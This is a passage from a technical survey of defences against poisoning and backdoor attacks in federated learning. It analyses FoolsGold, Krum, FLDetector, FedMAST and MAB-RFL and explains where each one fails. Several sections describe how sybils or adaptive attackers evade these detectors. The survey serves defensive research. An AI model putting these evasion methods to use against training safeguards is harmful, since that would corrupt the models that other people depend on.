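Assumpcao and Villas's scheme uses reported losses to choose who trains and to decide whether to keep a round, so a false report might make it cancel a good round or approve a bad one. They tested the scheme against harmful updates but not against false loss reports. They also left backdoors to future work, and an average loss on ordinary data is unlikely to reveal one.

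### Auditing the trend of reported losses

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, from January 2026, does deal with false losses. The server keeps a history of each client's reports and calculates the relative change from one round to the next:

Δ_i(t) = |ℓ_i(t) − ℓ_i(t−1)| / (ℓ_i(t−1) + ε)

Here ℓ_i(t) is the loss that client i reports in round t, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A fall from 2.0 to 1.8 gives a change of 0.1, and a jump from 1.8 to 5.4 gives a change of 2. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client whose loss hardly changes while it is still high, which is a possible sign of a free-rider. Once the loss is low, the server ignores small changes because honest clients' losses level off too.

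A flagged client stays in training, but the server gives its updates less weight for a fixed number of rounds. If the server flags the client again during that period, the period restarts. An honest client flagged by mistake therefore loses some influence temporarily but is not expelled.

The experiment had five clients with different sets of handwritten digits, one of which falsified its reported loss. After 20 rounds, the model's accuracy was 84% with the audit and 41% with plain averaging. The comparison is hard to interpret because plain averaging, as the paper defines it, does not use reported losses, so a false one should do no harm by itself. Either the malicious client's updates were also harmful or the losses affected the averaging some other way, and the paper does not explain which. The result is better evidence that giving this client less weight helped than that false reports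 are dangerous.

The paper gives no false positive or false negative rate, and it leaves colluding clients and sybils to future work. False positives seem likely when honest clients' data change, since a phone with a new batch of unfamiliar photographs may also report a jump in loss. The audit also needs each client's loss from the previous round, which is available when the same five clients train in every round but not when phones rarely take part.

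## FoolsGold and the search for clients that are too alike

Auditing clients one at a time cannot reveal that the same person controls several of them. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, proposed comparing clients with one another instead. Their defence, FoolsGold, is based on the assumption that honest clients have different data, so their updates point in different directions. If the updates of several clients keep pointing the same way, one party probably controls them all, and FoolsGold gives those clients less weight.

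An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), measured what a few sybils can do to an undefended model. Ten honest clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and each held examples of only one digit. The attacker tried to make the model read every 1 as a 7, and succeeded for 35.9% of the 1s with one malicious client and 96.2% with two. Two sybils were enough because only one honest client had any 1s. Accuracy on the remaining digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%, so an operator watching overall performance might not have suspected an attack.

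### Too far or too close

Krum favours updates with close neighbours and rejects outliers, while FoolsGold reduces the weight of updates that are too similar. Which works better depends on whether the honest or the malicious updates vary more. If honest clients have similar data, their updates cluster and an attacker tends to stand apart. If each honest client has its own kind of data, the honest updates scatter, and the tightest cluster may well be the sybils. The server cannot easily determine which case applies.

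The digit experiment is an extreme case of scattered honest clients. In 2020 Fung and colleagues repeated it with up to nine sybils and several robust aggregation rules. They gave Multi-Krum the exact number of sybils, which no real operator would know. Multi-Krum still did badly because it discarded honest updates and kept the sybils' similar ones. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of sybils grew.

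Checking updates against clean data didn't help either. In the 2018 version, the server scored each client by whether its updates improved the model on 10,000 digits of all kinds. With five sybils present, only the honest client that held the 1s avoided a negative score. The audit flagged all the sybils but had a false positive rate of 90%, because a client trained only on 4s will usually make the model worse at recognising other digits.

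### From update histories to weights

FoolsGold needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the number of attackers. It does need to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation, and at least one honest client must have data for each class. In every round the server does the following:

1. It adds each client's new update to the sum of that client's earlier updates. This sum, H_i, is the client's history. A single update depends on a small batch of examples and can point almost anywhere, but over many rounds this noise tends to average out.
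2. It calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of histories, cos(i, j) = H_i · H_j / (‖H_i‖ ‖H_j‖). The result is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The lengths of the histories make no difference.
3. It protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. Let v_i be client i's highest similarity to any other client. If v_j is larger than v_i, the server multiplies client i's similarity to client j by v_i/v_j. Fung and colleagues call this *pardoning*.
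4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then divides all the results by the largest, so that at least one client keeps its full weight.
5. It converts each result a into a final weight, ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Values of a below about 0.38 become 0, and values above about 0.62 become 1.

The server then multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds the results to the model. For neural networks, it compares only the parameters of the final layer, which directly determine the model's predictions. It can also count the most influential of these parameters more heavily in the comparison.

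Suppose clients A and B are sybils, and clients C and D are honest. The histories of A and B have a similarity of 0.95. C holds data from the class under attack, so its history partly resembles those of the sybils, with a similarity of 0.60 to A and 0.58 to B. D has a similarity of 0.20 to C and 0.10 to each sybil.

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Subtracted from 1 and rescaled | Final weight |
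|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sybil) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B (sybil) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C (honest) | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1 |
| D (honest) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1 |

Pardoning lowers C's similarity to A from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.60/0.95, or 0.38. Without this step, C would have ended up with a weight of only 0.5. Pardoning doesn't lower the sybils' similarity to each other, because they have the same v.

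The last step matters when there are many sybils. If the server stopped after rescaling, each sybil would keep a weight of 0.05, and 990 of them would together count for about as much as 50 honest clients.

Krum would make the opposite choice here. If the four clients sent updates of equal length with these same similarities, the squared distance between two updates would be 2 − 2cos(i, j). With f = 1, Krum scores each client by the distance to its single nearest neighbour, which gives 0.1 for A and B, 0.8 for C and 1.6 for D. It would keep one of the sybils and discard everyone else. (Four clients are too few for Krum's proof to apply, but the preference for tight clusters is the same in larger groups.)

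### Tests with sybils in the majority

The 2020 experiments used four tasks: recognising digits (ten honest clients), recognising faces (ten), classifying network traffic (23) and classifying product reviews (50). In the basic set-up, each class belonged to a single honest client, which suits FoolsGold. The attackers tried to make the model mistake one class for another.

In the tests on digits and faces, five groups of five sybils attacked at once, so sybils outnumbered honest clients 25 to 10. In the most extreme test, 990 sybils joined ten honest clients training on digits. Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold prevented most of the attacks while keeping accuracy high, and that larger groups were easier to detect because they gave the server more similar updates to compare. In the 2018 version of the paper, they also had five sybils try to make the model mistake one digit for another,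 for every possible pairing, and the highest attack success rate was 2%.

The FoolsGold experiments also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class per client to an even mixture of all classes. With five sybils and ten honest clients, the attack success rate stayed at about 1% or less throughout. Honest clients with the same mixture of data still trained on different random examples, and their update histories differed more than those of the sybils. This result is encouraging, but the tests used only ten honest clients and fairly simple attacks.

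Most of these tests left out the accumulated history and the weighting of influential parameters, which Fung and colleagues examined separately. When the sybils' updates were noisy, using the history stopped an attack that otherwise succeeded. Without pardoning, the attack on network traffic data still failed, but the error on the attacked class rose because FoolsGold penalised honest clients. Without the final conversion to weights, the attack by the 990 sybils succeeded.

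### Where the signal fails

FoolsGold did worst in the tests with one malicious client, partly because it missed the attacker, who had no accomplice to resemble. In the network traffic test, it also penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker. In a 2018 test where a single client tried to plant a backdoor in the digit model, the backdoor never worked, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model had become poor at recognising 7s. Fung and colleagues measured accuracy and attack success but not the share of honest clients penalised, so the false positive rate is unknown.

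One suggestion is to run Multi-Krum alongside FoolsGold and set it to expect one attacker. In a 2020 test on digits, the combination stopped both a group of five sybils and a lone attacker, whereas each defence alone let one of the attacks through. However, Multi-Krum then discards the most distant client's update in every round, even when there is no attacker. If that client is the only one with data for some class, the model may never learn that class.

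Another problem is that FoolsGold can exclude honest clients with nearly identical data. Suppose that ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.7 to one another. If they are the only clients, rescaling restores them all to full weight. Now an eleventh client joins whose similarity to each of the others is 0.1. Pardoning reduces its highest similarity to about 0.01, so after rescaling it has a value of 1 and the other ten have values of about 0.30, which the last step turns into zero. The newcomer alone then determines the update, and FoolsGold cannot distinguish an honest client with unusual data from a lone attacker.

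Sybils can also coordinate to make their updates look less alike, but the updates then become less focused on the attacker's goal. Fung and colleagues tested two such attacks. They reduced the success of one to almost nothing by comparing only the most influential 10% of parameters. Comparing only 1% lowered the model's accuracy, because honest clients began to look alike too. The other attack could still succeed with enough sybils. In one setting it needed at least ten for each honest client with data of the attacked class, compared with slightly more than one without a defence. FoolsGold therefore makes such an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and the 2020 paper lists coordinated sybils among the threats it does not handle well.

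Later work suggests that the number of attackers matters more than how they divide the task. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) ran 875 training experiments on coordinated backdoors. Adding attackers raised the success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Giving the same attackers different parts of the task had much less effect and sometimes reduced their success. These results support limiting the combined weight of sybils, provided the defence can recognise them.

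Comparing every pair of clients also takes far more computation as the number of clients grows. Fifty clients make 1,225 pairs, which the 2020 prototype compared in less than 1.5 seconds, but a million clients would make about 500 billion. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises this computation and the memory needed for the histories. It proposes SybilWall, which applies the same idea in networks without a central server.

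### How FoolsGold has fared since 2025

Two independent comparisons from 2025 are much less favourable to FoolsGold than the original tests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose paper shares the short title *SoK* with another, tested 17 defences with all clients taking part in every round. The table shows their results for handwritten digits, averaged over seven attacks that try to plant particular errors. "Even" data means every client has the same mixture of digits.

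| Local steps per round | Clients' data | Attack success, Krum | Attack success, FoolsGold | Accuracy, Krum | Accuracy, FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Even | 11.7% | 58.4% | 94.5% | 69.6% |
| One | Uneven | 39.0% | 21.7% | 75.7% | 62.4% |
| Several | Even | 20.0% | 76.0% | 96.8% | 42.6% |
| Several | Uneven | 45.8% | 35.5% | 86.7% | 24.8% |

The contradiction between the two signals shows in the attack success rates, where Krum does better when honest clients are alike and FoolsGold does better when they differ. But FoolsGold's advantage on uneven data is of little use, because the model gets only 24.8% of digits right, compared with 83.6% for plain averaging under the same attacks. Zhang and colleagues blame settings that suit some datasets but not others. They have no FoolsGold results for the photographs in CIFAR-10 because unsuitable settings caused errors when they ran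 it.

FoolsGold did better against attacks on overall accuracy, which it was not designed to stop. With uneven data and one local step, the digit model averaged 81.1% accuracy under FoolsGold, compared with 47.0% under plain averaging and 45.5% under Krum. With several local steps, FoolsGold's average fell to 41.5%, below plain averaging's 56.5%.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested defences under conditions closer to those of a phone service, in which the server draws a few clients at random each round and 10% of all clients are malicious. Against a simple backdoor, FoolsGold was worse than no defence. The backdoor worked on 86.5% of CIFAR-10 test images under FoolsGold, 58.2% under plain averaging and 5.1% under Krum. On handwritten characters from FEMNIST, the figures were 98.3%, 65.2% and 0.2%. FoolsGold did better than plain averaging against two other backdoors on CIFAR-10,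 cutting their success rates from 37.8% to 22.6% and from 46.6% to 14.5%.

The way the server sampled clients probably explains much of this. For CIFAR-10 it drew ten of 100 clients per round, so a typical round had one attacker and nine honest clients. This resembles the case of the eleventh client above, in which the client unlike the others gains weight and the rest lose it. For FEMNIST the server drew 30 of 3,550 clients per round, so each took part only two or three times during the 300 rounds of the attack, which left FoolsGold very little history to compare. The attackers also had different data from one another, unlike the sybils in the original tests with single-digit clients.

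Krum's success here does not show that distance is a reliable signal in general. Another backdoor on FEMNIST worked on 96.5% of test images despite Krum. *BackDFL* (2026), which compared defences in networks where clients exchange models without a server, found that Multi-Krum was one of the two defences that deteriorated most when honest clients' data differed.

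## FLDetector and each client's consistency over time

Krum and FoolsGold compare clients with one another, so an honest client with unusual data may look suspicious in every round. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each client with its own past. An honest client computes every update from its own data by the same procedure, so its next update depends largely on its last one and on how the shared model has changed in between. The server knows both and can use them to predict the next update. A client that keeps sending updates quite different from this prediction is probably not following the procedure.

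In principle, this signal is fairer to unusual clients. A hospital that treats rare diseases may send updates unlike anyone else's, but they should differ in much the same way each time.

### Predicting the next update

Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple form of federated learning in which each client takes one training step per round. Client i computes the gradient of its loss on all its data at the current model w(t) and sends this gradient, g_i(t), to the server. The server then moves the model a small distance in the direction opposite to the combined gradient.

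For a model with one parameter, the gradient is the slope of the loss curve, and the curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. Suppose a client's loss is (w − 3)². The slope is 2(w − 3) and the curvature is 2 everywhere. At w = 0, the client sends a gradient of −6. If the server then moves the model to w = 1, the client's next gradient should be −6 + 2 × 1 = −4. If the client sends 5 instead, its gradient is 9 away from the prediction.

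For a model with many parameters, the Cauchy mean value theorem gives the same relationship:

g_i(t) = g_i(t−1) + H_i(t) · (w(t) − w(t−1))

H_i(t) is the client's Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction, averaged along the line between the two models. The equation holds exactly for an honest client, but the server cannot calculate H_i(t) without the client's data. Even with the data, the table would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

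FLDetector therefore estimates the curvature with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that infers it from how gradients changed as the model moved. The inputs are the changes in the model and in the combined update over the last ten rounds. L-BFGS can multiply the estimated Hessian, Ĥ(t), by the latest change in the model without ever writing out the table. To save computation, the server uses one estimate for all clients, and its prediction for client i is:

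ĝ_i(t) = g_i(t−1) + Ĥ(t) · (w(t) − w(t−1))

The shared estimate reintroduces some of the problems caused by heterogeneous data. If a client's data differ from the rest, its curvature will differ too, and the server will predict its honest updates less accurately.

### From distances to exclusion

In each round the server turns these predictions into a decision as follows:

1. It measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual update, d_i(t) = ‖ĝ_i(t) − g_i(t)‖.
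2. It divides each distance by the sum of all clients' distances. Distances of 1, 1, 2 and 6 become 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.
3. It averages each client's results over the last N rounds, with N set to 10. This gives the suspicion score, s_i(t) = (1/N) · Σ d_i(r) / Σ_j d_j(r), where the outer sum runs over those rounds.
4. It checks whether the scores form more than one group, using a method called the gap statistic. The server sorts the scores into one group, then two, and so on up to ten, and compares how tight the groups are with those in 20 sets of random numbers. If a single group fits well enough, the server flags nobody.
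5. Otherwise it splits the clients into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each score with the nearest group average. It flags everyone in the group with the higher average score.

The server then permanently removes the flagged clients and restarts training with the rest. In the 2022 experiments, it began checking in round 50 because the first few dozen rounds could be unstable. Restarting after 60 of 2,000 planned rounds wastes little work, but a late detection would waste much more.

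Like FoolsGold, FLDetector needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the number of attackers, but it needs access to individual updates and a way to identify each client across rounds.

### The 2022 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 clients each, and on FEMNIST characters with 300 clients, one for each writer. In the main tests, 28% of clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. One attack was designed to lower overall accuracy and three were designed to plant backdoors. The server combined updates by plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean or the median.

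FLDetector worked best alongside a robust aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, one backdoor worked on 95.2% of test images without FLDetector and on 1.8% with it. Under the attack on overall accuracy, the model was 27.8% accurate without FLDetector and 65.9% accurate with it, about the same as with no attack. The table gives the highest error rates across the four attacks.

| Data | False positives, plain averaging | False negatives, plain averaging | False positives, median | False negatives, median |
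|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 22% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 36% | 15% | 7% |
| FEMNIST | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the difference probably arises because the server estimates curvature from the combined updates. If malicious clients distort the combined updates, they also distort the predictions for the other clients.

The aggregation rule also has to limit the effect of any attackers that FLDetector misses. In the CIFAR-10 test where the backdoor's success rate fell to 1.8%, FLDetector missed two of the 28 malicious clients and removed about 11 of the 72 honest ones. Median aggregation limited the effect of the remaining two. Plain averaging failed in two tests on handwritten digits, where FLDetector missed three attackers each time and their backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

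The digit results are less informative with the median, which on its own held those same two backdoors to 0.5%. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem in *Decoding FL Defenses*. About 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used only this digit dataset, on which models resist poisoning anyway.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the curvature estimate improved detection. On FEMNIST with median aggregation, under the attack on overall accuracy, FLDetector classified every client correctly. A version that predicted each client would repeat its last update classified 67% correctly, and one that used only the length of updates classified 13% correctly. On CIFAR-10 the simpler versions sometimes did as well as FLDetector, so the benefit of the curvature estimate depends on the data and the attack.

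### When most flagged clients are honest

On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed no attackers, but in the worst case it flagged 20% of honest clients. How serious this is depends on the number of attackers, so the following calculation varies that number among the 300 clients and keeps both error rates fixed.

| Malicious clients | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
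|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 84 | 43 | 66% |
| 30 | 30 | 54 | 36% |
| 3 | 3 | 59 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0% |

With 84 attackers, as in the experiment, about two thirds of the flagged clients are malicious. If there were only three attackers, about one in twenty would be, and the server would expel 59 honest clients to remove them. Three attackers among 300 clients is 1%, far below the 28% in these experiments but still ten times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested as realistic for large services. Even at a false positive rate of 3%, the highest on FEMNIST with a robust aggregation rule, the server would flag nine honest clients along with the three attackers.

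FLDetector's error rates may change when no client is malicious. The gap statistic should then find a single group of scores and clear every client. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, tested this case on five image datasets and found that FLDetector cleared only 52% to 68% of clients, wrongly flagging the rest.

Those figures come from researchers proposing a rival defence, and their set-up differed from the original in two ways. Their clients computed each gradient from a random batch of examples, which makes even an honest client less predictable. The researchers also ran FLDetector in every round and averaged the results, whereas the original method stops at the first detection. Stopping at the first detection is hardly safer, though, because a server that checks for 1,000 rounds has many chances of a false alarm, and one is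 enough to expel clients permanently.

When 30% of clients were malicious, FLDetector classified between 69% and 100% of clients correctly, depending on the dataset and attack. In one test on photographs, it scored 70% by classifying every client as honest. The headings of the two error rates appear to be swapped in the published table, because the rates match the accuracy figures only when the headings are reversed. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client's update for the current round but let the client continue. They argue that attackers may be active only in some rounds, and that permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

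### Limits of the proof

Zhang and colleagues prove that a malicious client has a higher expected suspicion score than an honest one, but only under narrow conditions. All clients must draw their data from the same distribution, and the malicious ones must attack only by reversing the sign of their updates. The server must use plain averaging, with a learning rate (the size of each step) below 1/((N + 2)L), where L is the limit on how quickly gradients can change.

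FLDetector did worst overall with plain averaging, and a difference in expected scores does not bound either error rate. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the malicious client's previous update as honest, although in the theorem the client reverses every update.

The evidence that FLDetector works on uneven data is experimental. In the main tests on digits and photographs, the clients' data already differed moderately. When Zhang and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 data more uneven or added attackers, detection accuracy held up to a point and then fell. The decline began above 30 malicious clients in 100 for the attack on overall accuracy, and above 20 for one of the backdoor attacks.

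### Clients that take part only now and then

The assumption that every client takes part in every round is realistic for some federations. Khan and colleagues distinguish *cross-silo* federations, in which up to about 100 organisations such as banks or hospitals all take part in every round, from *cross-device* ones, in which the server selects a tiny fraction of many phones or other devices. FLDetector suits cross-silo federations because it predicts each client's update starting from the one that client sent in the previous round. If the server selects 10% of clients at random each round, only about one in ten of those selected will have sent an update in the previous round.

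A server could make do with less regular observations, but it still needs enough of them. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, calculate how often such audits run short. If a client takes part in each round with probability q, and the audit needs m observations within T rounds, the chance of having too few is at least

1 − qT/m

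If a client takes part in 1% of rounds, an audit that needs ten observations of it within 200 rounds will fail to get them more than 99.9% of the time.

The number of observations needed depends on how much an honest client's updates vary. Behfar and Mortier use the standard formula for the sample size of a statistical test:

K ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / ‖b‖²

Here ‖b‖ is the size of the shift that a malicious client adds to its updates, σ is the size of the random variation, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the operator will accept. For a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. If the variation is twice as large as the shift, the audit needs 32 observations. A client that participates in a tenth of the rounds would need about 320 rounds to supply them.

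Behfar and Mortier propose training several models in parallel, each on its own random draw of clients. If one model diverges from the others, the server checks the clients that trained it to find those responsible. In simulations of up to 100 clients training a small language model, they report earlier and more reliable detection than from auditing individual clients' histories. The method needs less history per client, but according to their formula, differences among honest clients also make the models diverge.

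### Attackers who pause or adapt

FLDetector's suspicion score covers only the last ten rounds, so earlier misconduct does not count towards it. In a 2022 test on handwritten digits, the malicious clients attacked for 50 rounds out of every 100. Their average score rose quickly when an attack began and returned to about the honest clients' level when it stopped. The scores clearly separated malicious from honest clients during attacks, and FLDetector could identify the malicious ones at about round 60, ten rounds after the first attack began.

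*STAR-FL* (2026) addresses clients that poison their data only in some rounds. Its server predicts each client's update from a moving average that gives older updates less weight but never drops them. It then compares the directions of the predicted and actual updates, splits clients into two groups by how well the directions agree, and flags the smaller group. Flagging the smaller group assumes that most clients are honest, whereas FLDetector flags the group with the higher scores whatever its size.

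Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about FLDetector. They adapted one backdoor attack so that the malicious clients gave up some effectiveness to be harder to detect. On CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, detection accuracy fell as the clients put more weight on avoiding detection, but the backdoor's success rate stayed low because the malicious updates also did less harm.

That result did not hold for all attackers. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that malicious clients defeated FLDetector by acting consistently across rounds, raising the model's error rate on handwritten digits from 4.72% to 90.02%. Consistency therefore does not prove that a client is honest, although it may still be useful alongside other signals.

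### FedMAST and the use of several signals

In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) describe FedMAST, a defence that compares clients with each other and also uses two kinds of history. It needs stable client identities but does not require clients to take part in consecutive rounds.

The server first reduces each update to 22 numbers, or features. These describe its length, its direction, how the changes are spread over the layers of the network, the statistical shape of the changes, and how well individual layers agree with those of other clients. To put the features on a common scale, the server calculates

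z = (x − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

for each one. The median is taken over the clients in the round, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from it.

Three tests use these features. The first checks whether a client stands out from the others in the round, and the second checks whether it stands out on any of four pairs of related features, with each pair taken together. The third compares the client with updates that the server accepted earlier. The server flags a client only if it fails at least two tests.

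A fourth test follows each client over time. Using six further features, the server measures whether a client's changes to certain layers are concentrated in one dominant pattern or spread over many. The result, s, is positive if they are more spread out than usual and negative if they are more concentrated. Each time the client takes part, the server updates a running record:

D(new) = 0.7 · D(old) + 0.3 · s

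Random deviations in opposite directions tend to cancel out, while a small but persistent deviation remains visible. After five appearances, the server flags a client if its record exceeds both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of all clients with enough appearances. Because the second threshold is relative, this test can flag up to about 15% of those clients even if all are honest.

The server can take the history for the third test from attack-free rounds run beforehand or build it during training. If built during training, the history covers a rolling window of 20 rounds and includes only low-risk updates from rounds without signs of an attack, so that malicious updates are less likely to shift the standard. If a round looks suspicious, the server takes the median of the accepted updates instead of the mean.

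In the main experiments, 100 clients trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds. The server drew ten clients per round, and one to four of them were malicious once an attack had begun. Over the last 100 rounds, six backdoors worked on 0.9% to 2.6% of test images under FedMAST, compared with 85% to 100% under the other defences tested. A seventh attack, which Subramanian and colleagues designed to avoid FedMAST, succeeded about 1% of the time. They left for future work sybils, clients that return under new identities, and attackers who directly target the running record.

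These main tests used a clean history from 50 attack-free rounds, which a real operator may not have. In a separate test without a clean history, malicious clients were active from the start. FedMAST accepted their updates during two warm-up rounds, and the backdoor reached a success rate of 20.5%. FedMAST then rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates.

Against one of the backdoors, FedMAST caught 99.7% of the malicious updates, but only 67.5% without its history and 29.6% without the running record of each client's changes. But in another attack, the running record alone flagged none of the malicious updates, while the other three tests caught them every time.

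FedMAST's drawback is its high false positive rate. It rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates in the six main tests, and up to 29% in tests that varied how uneven the data were. At 24%, if one client in 100 were malicious, the server would reject about 25 honest updates for every malicious one. A rejection applies only to the current round, so a single mistake matters less than it does under FLDetector.

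But the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same clients. Across the six tests, five clients sent 6.5% of the honest updates but accounted for a third of the wrongful rejections. The server rejected 69% of their updates, which is close to excluding them. Unusual data may not explain this, at least not in an obvious way. In a test with more uneven data, the five clients with the most rejections had a mix of classes much like everyone else's. Overall accuracy in that test fell by only half a percentage point, so an operator watching accuracy alone would hardly have noticed that these clients' updates were missing.

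## MAB-RFL and selection by past record

A server that catches a malicious update can discard it, but if it selects clients at random, it will soon select the sender again. *Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced MAB-RFL, which uses the results of earlier audits to decide which clients to select. The name combines "multi-armed bandit", the gambler's problem that also underlies Oort, with "robust federated learning".

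Wan and colleagues motivated the idea with a small comparison in 2022. A federation had 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and the server chose ten per round. In one version it chose at random and then discarded every malicious update. In the other it chose only honest clients, which made training faster and the final accuracy about 5% higher. Both versions assume that the server knows who is malicious, so the comparison shows the most that selection could add to a perfect audit. Part of the gap probably arises because a random ten includes three malicious clients on average, which leaves only seven updates to combine. A server could replace the discarded updates by drawing 14 or 15 clients, but this would require more communication.

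### From audit results to a chance of selection

For each client, the server keeps a count B of accepted updates and a count M of rejected ones, both starting at 1. In every round, it draws a number p for each client from the distribution Beta(B, M) and selects that client with probability p. The Beta distribution describes a reasonable belief about an unknown probability after some successes and failures. Its mean is B/(B + M), and it narrows as the counts grow. A new client has an even chance of selection, so about 25 of 50 clients take part in the first round. If the draws select no clients, the server picks a random group.

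MAB-RFL adapts Thompson sampling, in which a gambler draws a random number from each slot machine's distribution and plays the machine with the highest number. A machine that has been played only a few times has a wide distribution, so its number is occasionally high and the gambler tries it again. MAB-RFL instead draws p for each client and selects that client with probability p, without comparing the draws. The client's overall chance of selection is exactly the distribution's mean, B/(B + M), however wide the distribution is. Rarely selected clients therefore don't get the benefit that Wan and colleagues expected, and the server could skip the draw and use the mean.

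Scores of this kind are older than federated learning. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed one for online commerce, and the related method of subjective logic also tracks uncertainty. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) used Beta counts to weight clients' updates and permanently blocked clients that had sent enough bad ones. MAB-RFL never blocks clients, so one with ten rejections and no acceptances still has a 1 in 12 chance of being selected.

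Selecting clients by past record compounds the effects of the audit's correct and incorrect decisions. If the audit accepts a fixed share *a* of a client's updates, the client's chance of selection approaches *a* in the long run. Since each update must still pass the audit, the client contributes to about *a*² of all rounds. A malicious client that the audit misses 10% of the time gets its updates into 1% of rounds, compared with 10% if the server invited every client. An honest client that the audit wrongly flags 40% of the time contributes to 36% of rounds instead of 60%.

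### The two audits behind the counts

One audit looks for sybils. The server treats each update as a point in a graph and joins two points if the cosine similarity of their updates reaches a threshold that falls over time:

max(c_max · e^((1 − t)/20), c_min)

The server rejects the largest group of updates connected by similarity above a threshold. For CIFAR-10, the threshold starts at 0.3 in round 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.1 in round 23. It can be this low because honest updates soon point in nearly unrelated directions. In the 2022 measurements, the highest similarity between any two honest updates fell to about zero within several rounds, even when all clients had the same mixture of data.

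FoolsGold relies on the same signal but compares clients' accumulated histories and protects honest clients that resemble a sybil. MAB-RFL has no such protection, so one strong resemblance is enough to put an honest client in the group. Taken literally, the published rule also rejects at least one client in every round, because when no two updates are similar, the largest connected group is a single client.

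The other audit examines the remaining clients. To smooth out chance variation, the server computes a momentum vector for each:

m(t) = g(t) + λ^(t − s) · m(s)

Here g(t) is the client's new update and s is the last round it took part in. With λ set to 0.1, a momentum vector from the previous round has a weight of 0.1 and one from two rounds ago has a weight of 0.01, so the audit depends almost entirely on the latest update. The server scales all the vectors to the same length and reduces them to their main features. It then merges similar vectors step by step until two groups remain. If the average directions of the two groups are less than 90 degrees apart (the threshold used for CIFAR-10), the server accepts every client. Otherwise it rejects the smaller group, on the assumption that most of the selected clients are honest.

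The server adds one to B for every accepted client and one to M for every rejected client. It averages the accepted vectors after rescaling, so no client gains influence by sending a larger update. MAB-RFL needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the number of attackers, but the server must see individual updates.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The 2022 experiments used 50 clients with moderately uneven data and ran for 100 rounds. Without attackers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.33% with MAB-RFL, 77.02% with plain averaging and 75.07% with the median. The table shows accuracy in two cases. In the first, malicious clients trained on corrupted labels. In the second, which was the most damaging of the three attacks, they altered their updates with full knowledge of the honest updates and the server's defence.

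| Malicious clients | Corrupted labels, MAB-RFL | Corrupted labels, median | Strongest attack, MAB-RFL | Strongest attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.09% | 74.86% | 76.25% | 65.33% |
| 20% | 77.27% | 71.19% | 73.70% | 62.43% |
| 30% | 75.61% | 68.03% | 70.35% | 48.49% |
| 40% | 73.28% | 60.75% | 67.35% | 10.00% |
| 48% | 73.78% | 46.41% | 67.90% | 10.00% |

Wan and colleagues write that on this dataset "all the attacks pose no impact on MAB-RFL". That is fair for 10% malicious clients but not for 40%, where the strongest attack lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. MAB-RFL still did far better than the median, which did no better than guessing among ten classes. DnC came closest to MAB-RFL. It removes outliers along the direction in which updates vary most and must be given the number of malicious clients. Under the strongest attack, DnC reached 70.28% accuracy with 30%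 malicious clients, practically the same as MAB-RFL, and 65.22% with 40%.

These figures measure the audits and the selection together. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same researchers, tested them separately in a successor to MAB-RFL with similar audits. On CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients, replacing selection by record with ordinary selection lowered accuracy by 0.57 to 3.37 percentage points, depending on the attack. Removing the audit suited to the attack usually lowered it more, by up to 10.5 points. Selection by record therefore seems useful alongside a good audit, but not as a substitute for one.

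### When good conduct lies in the past

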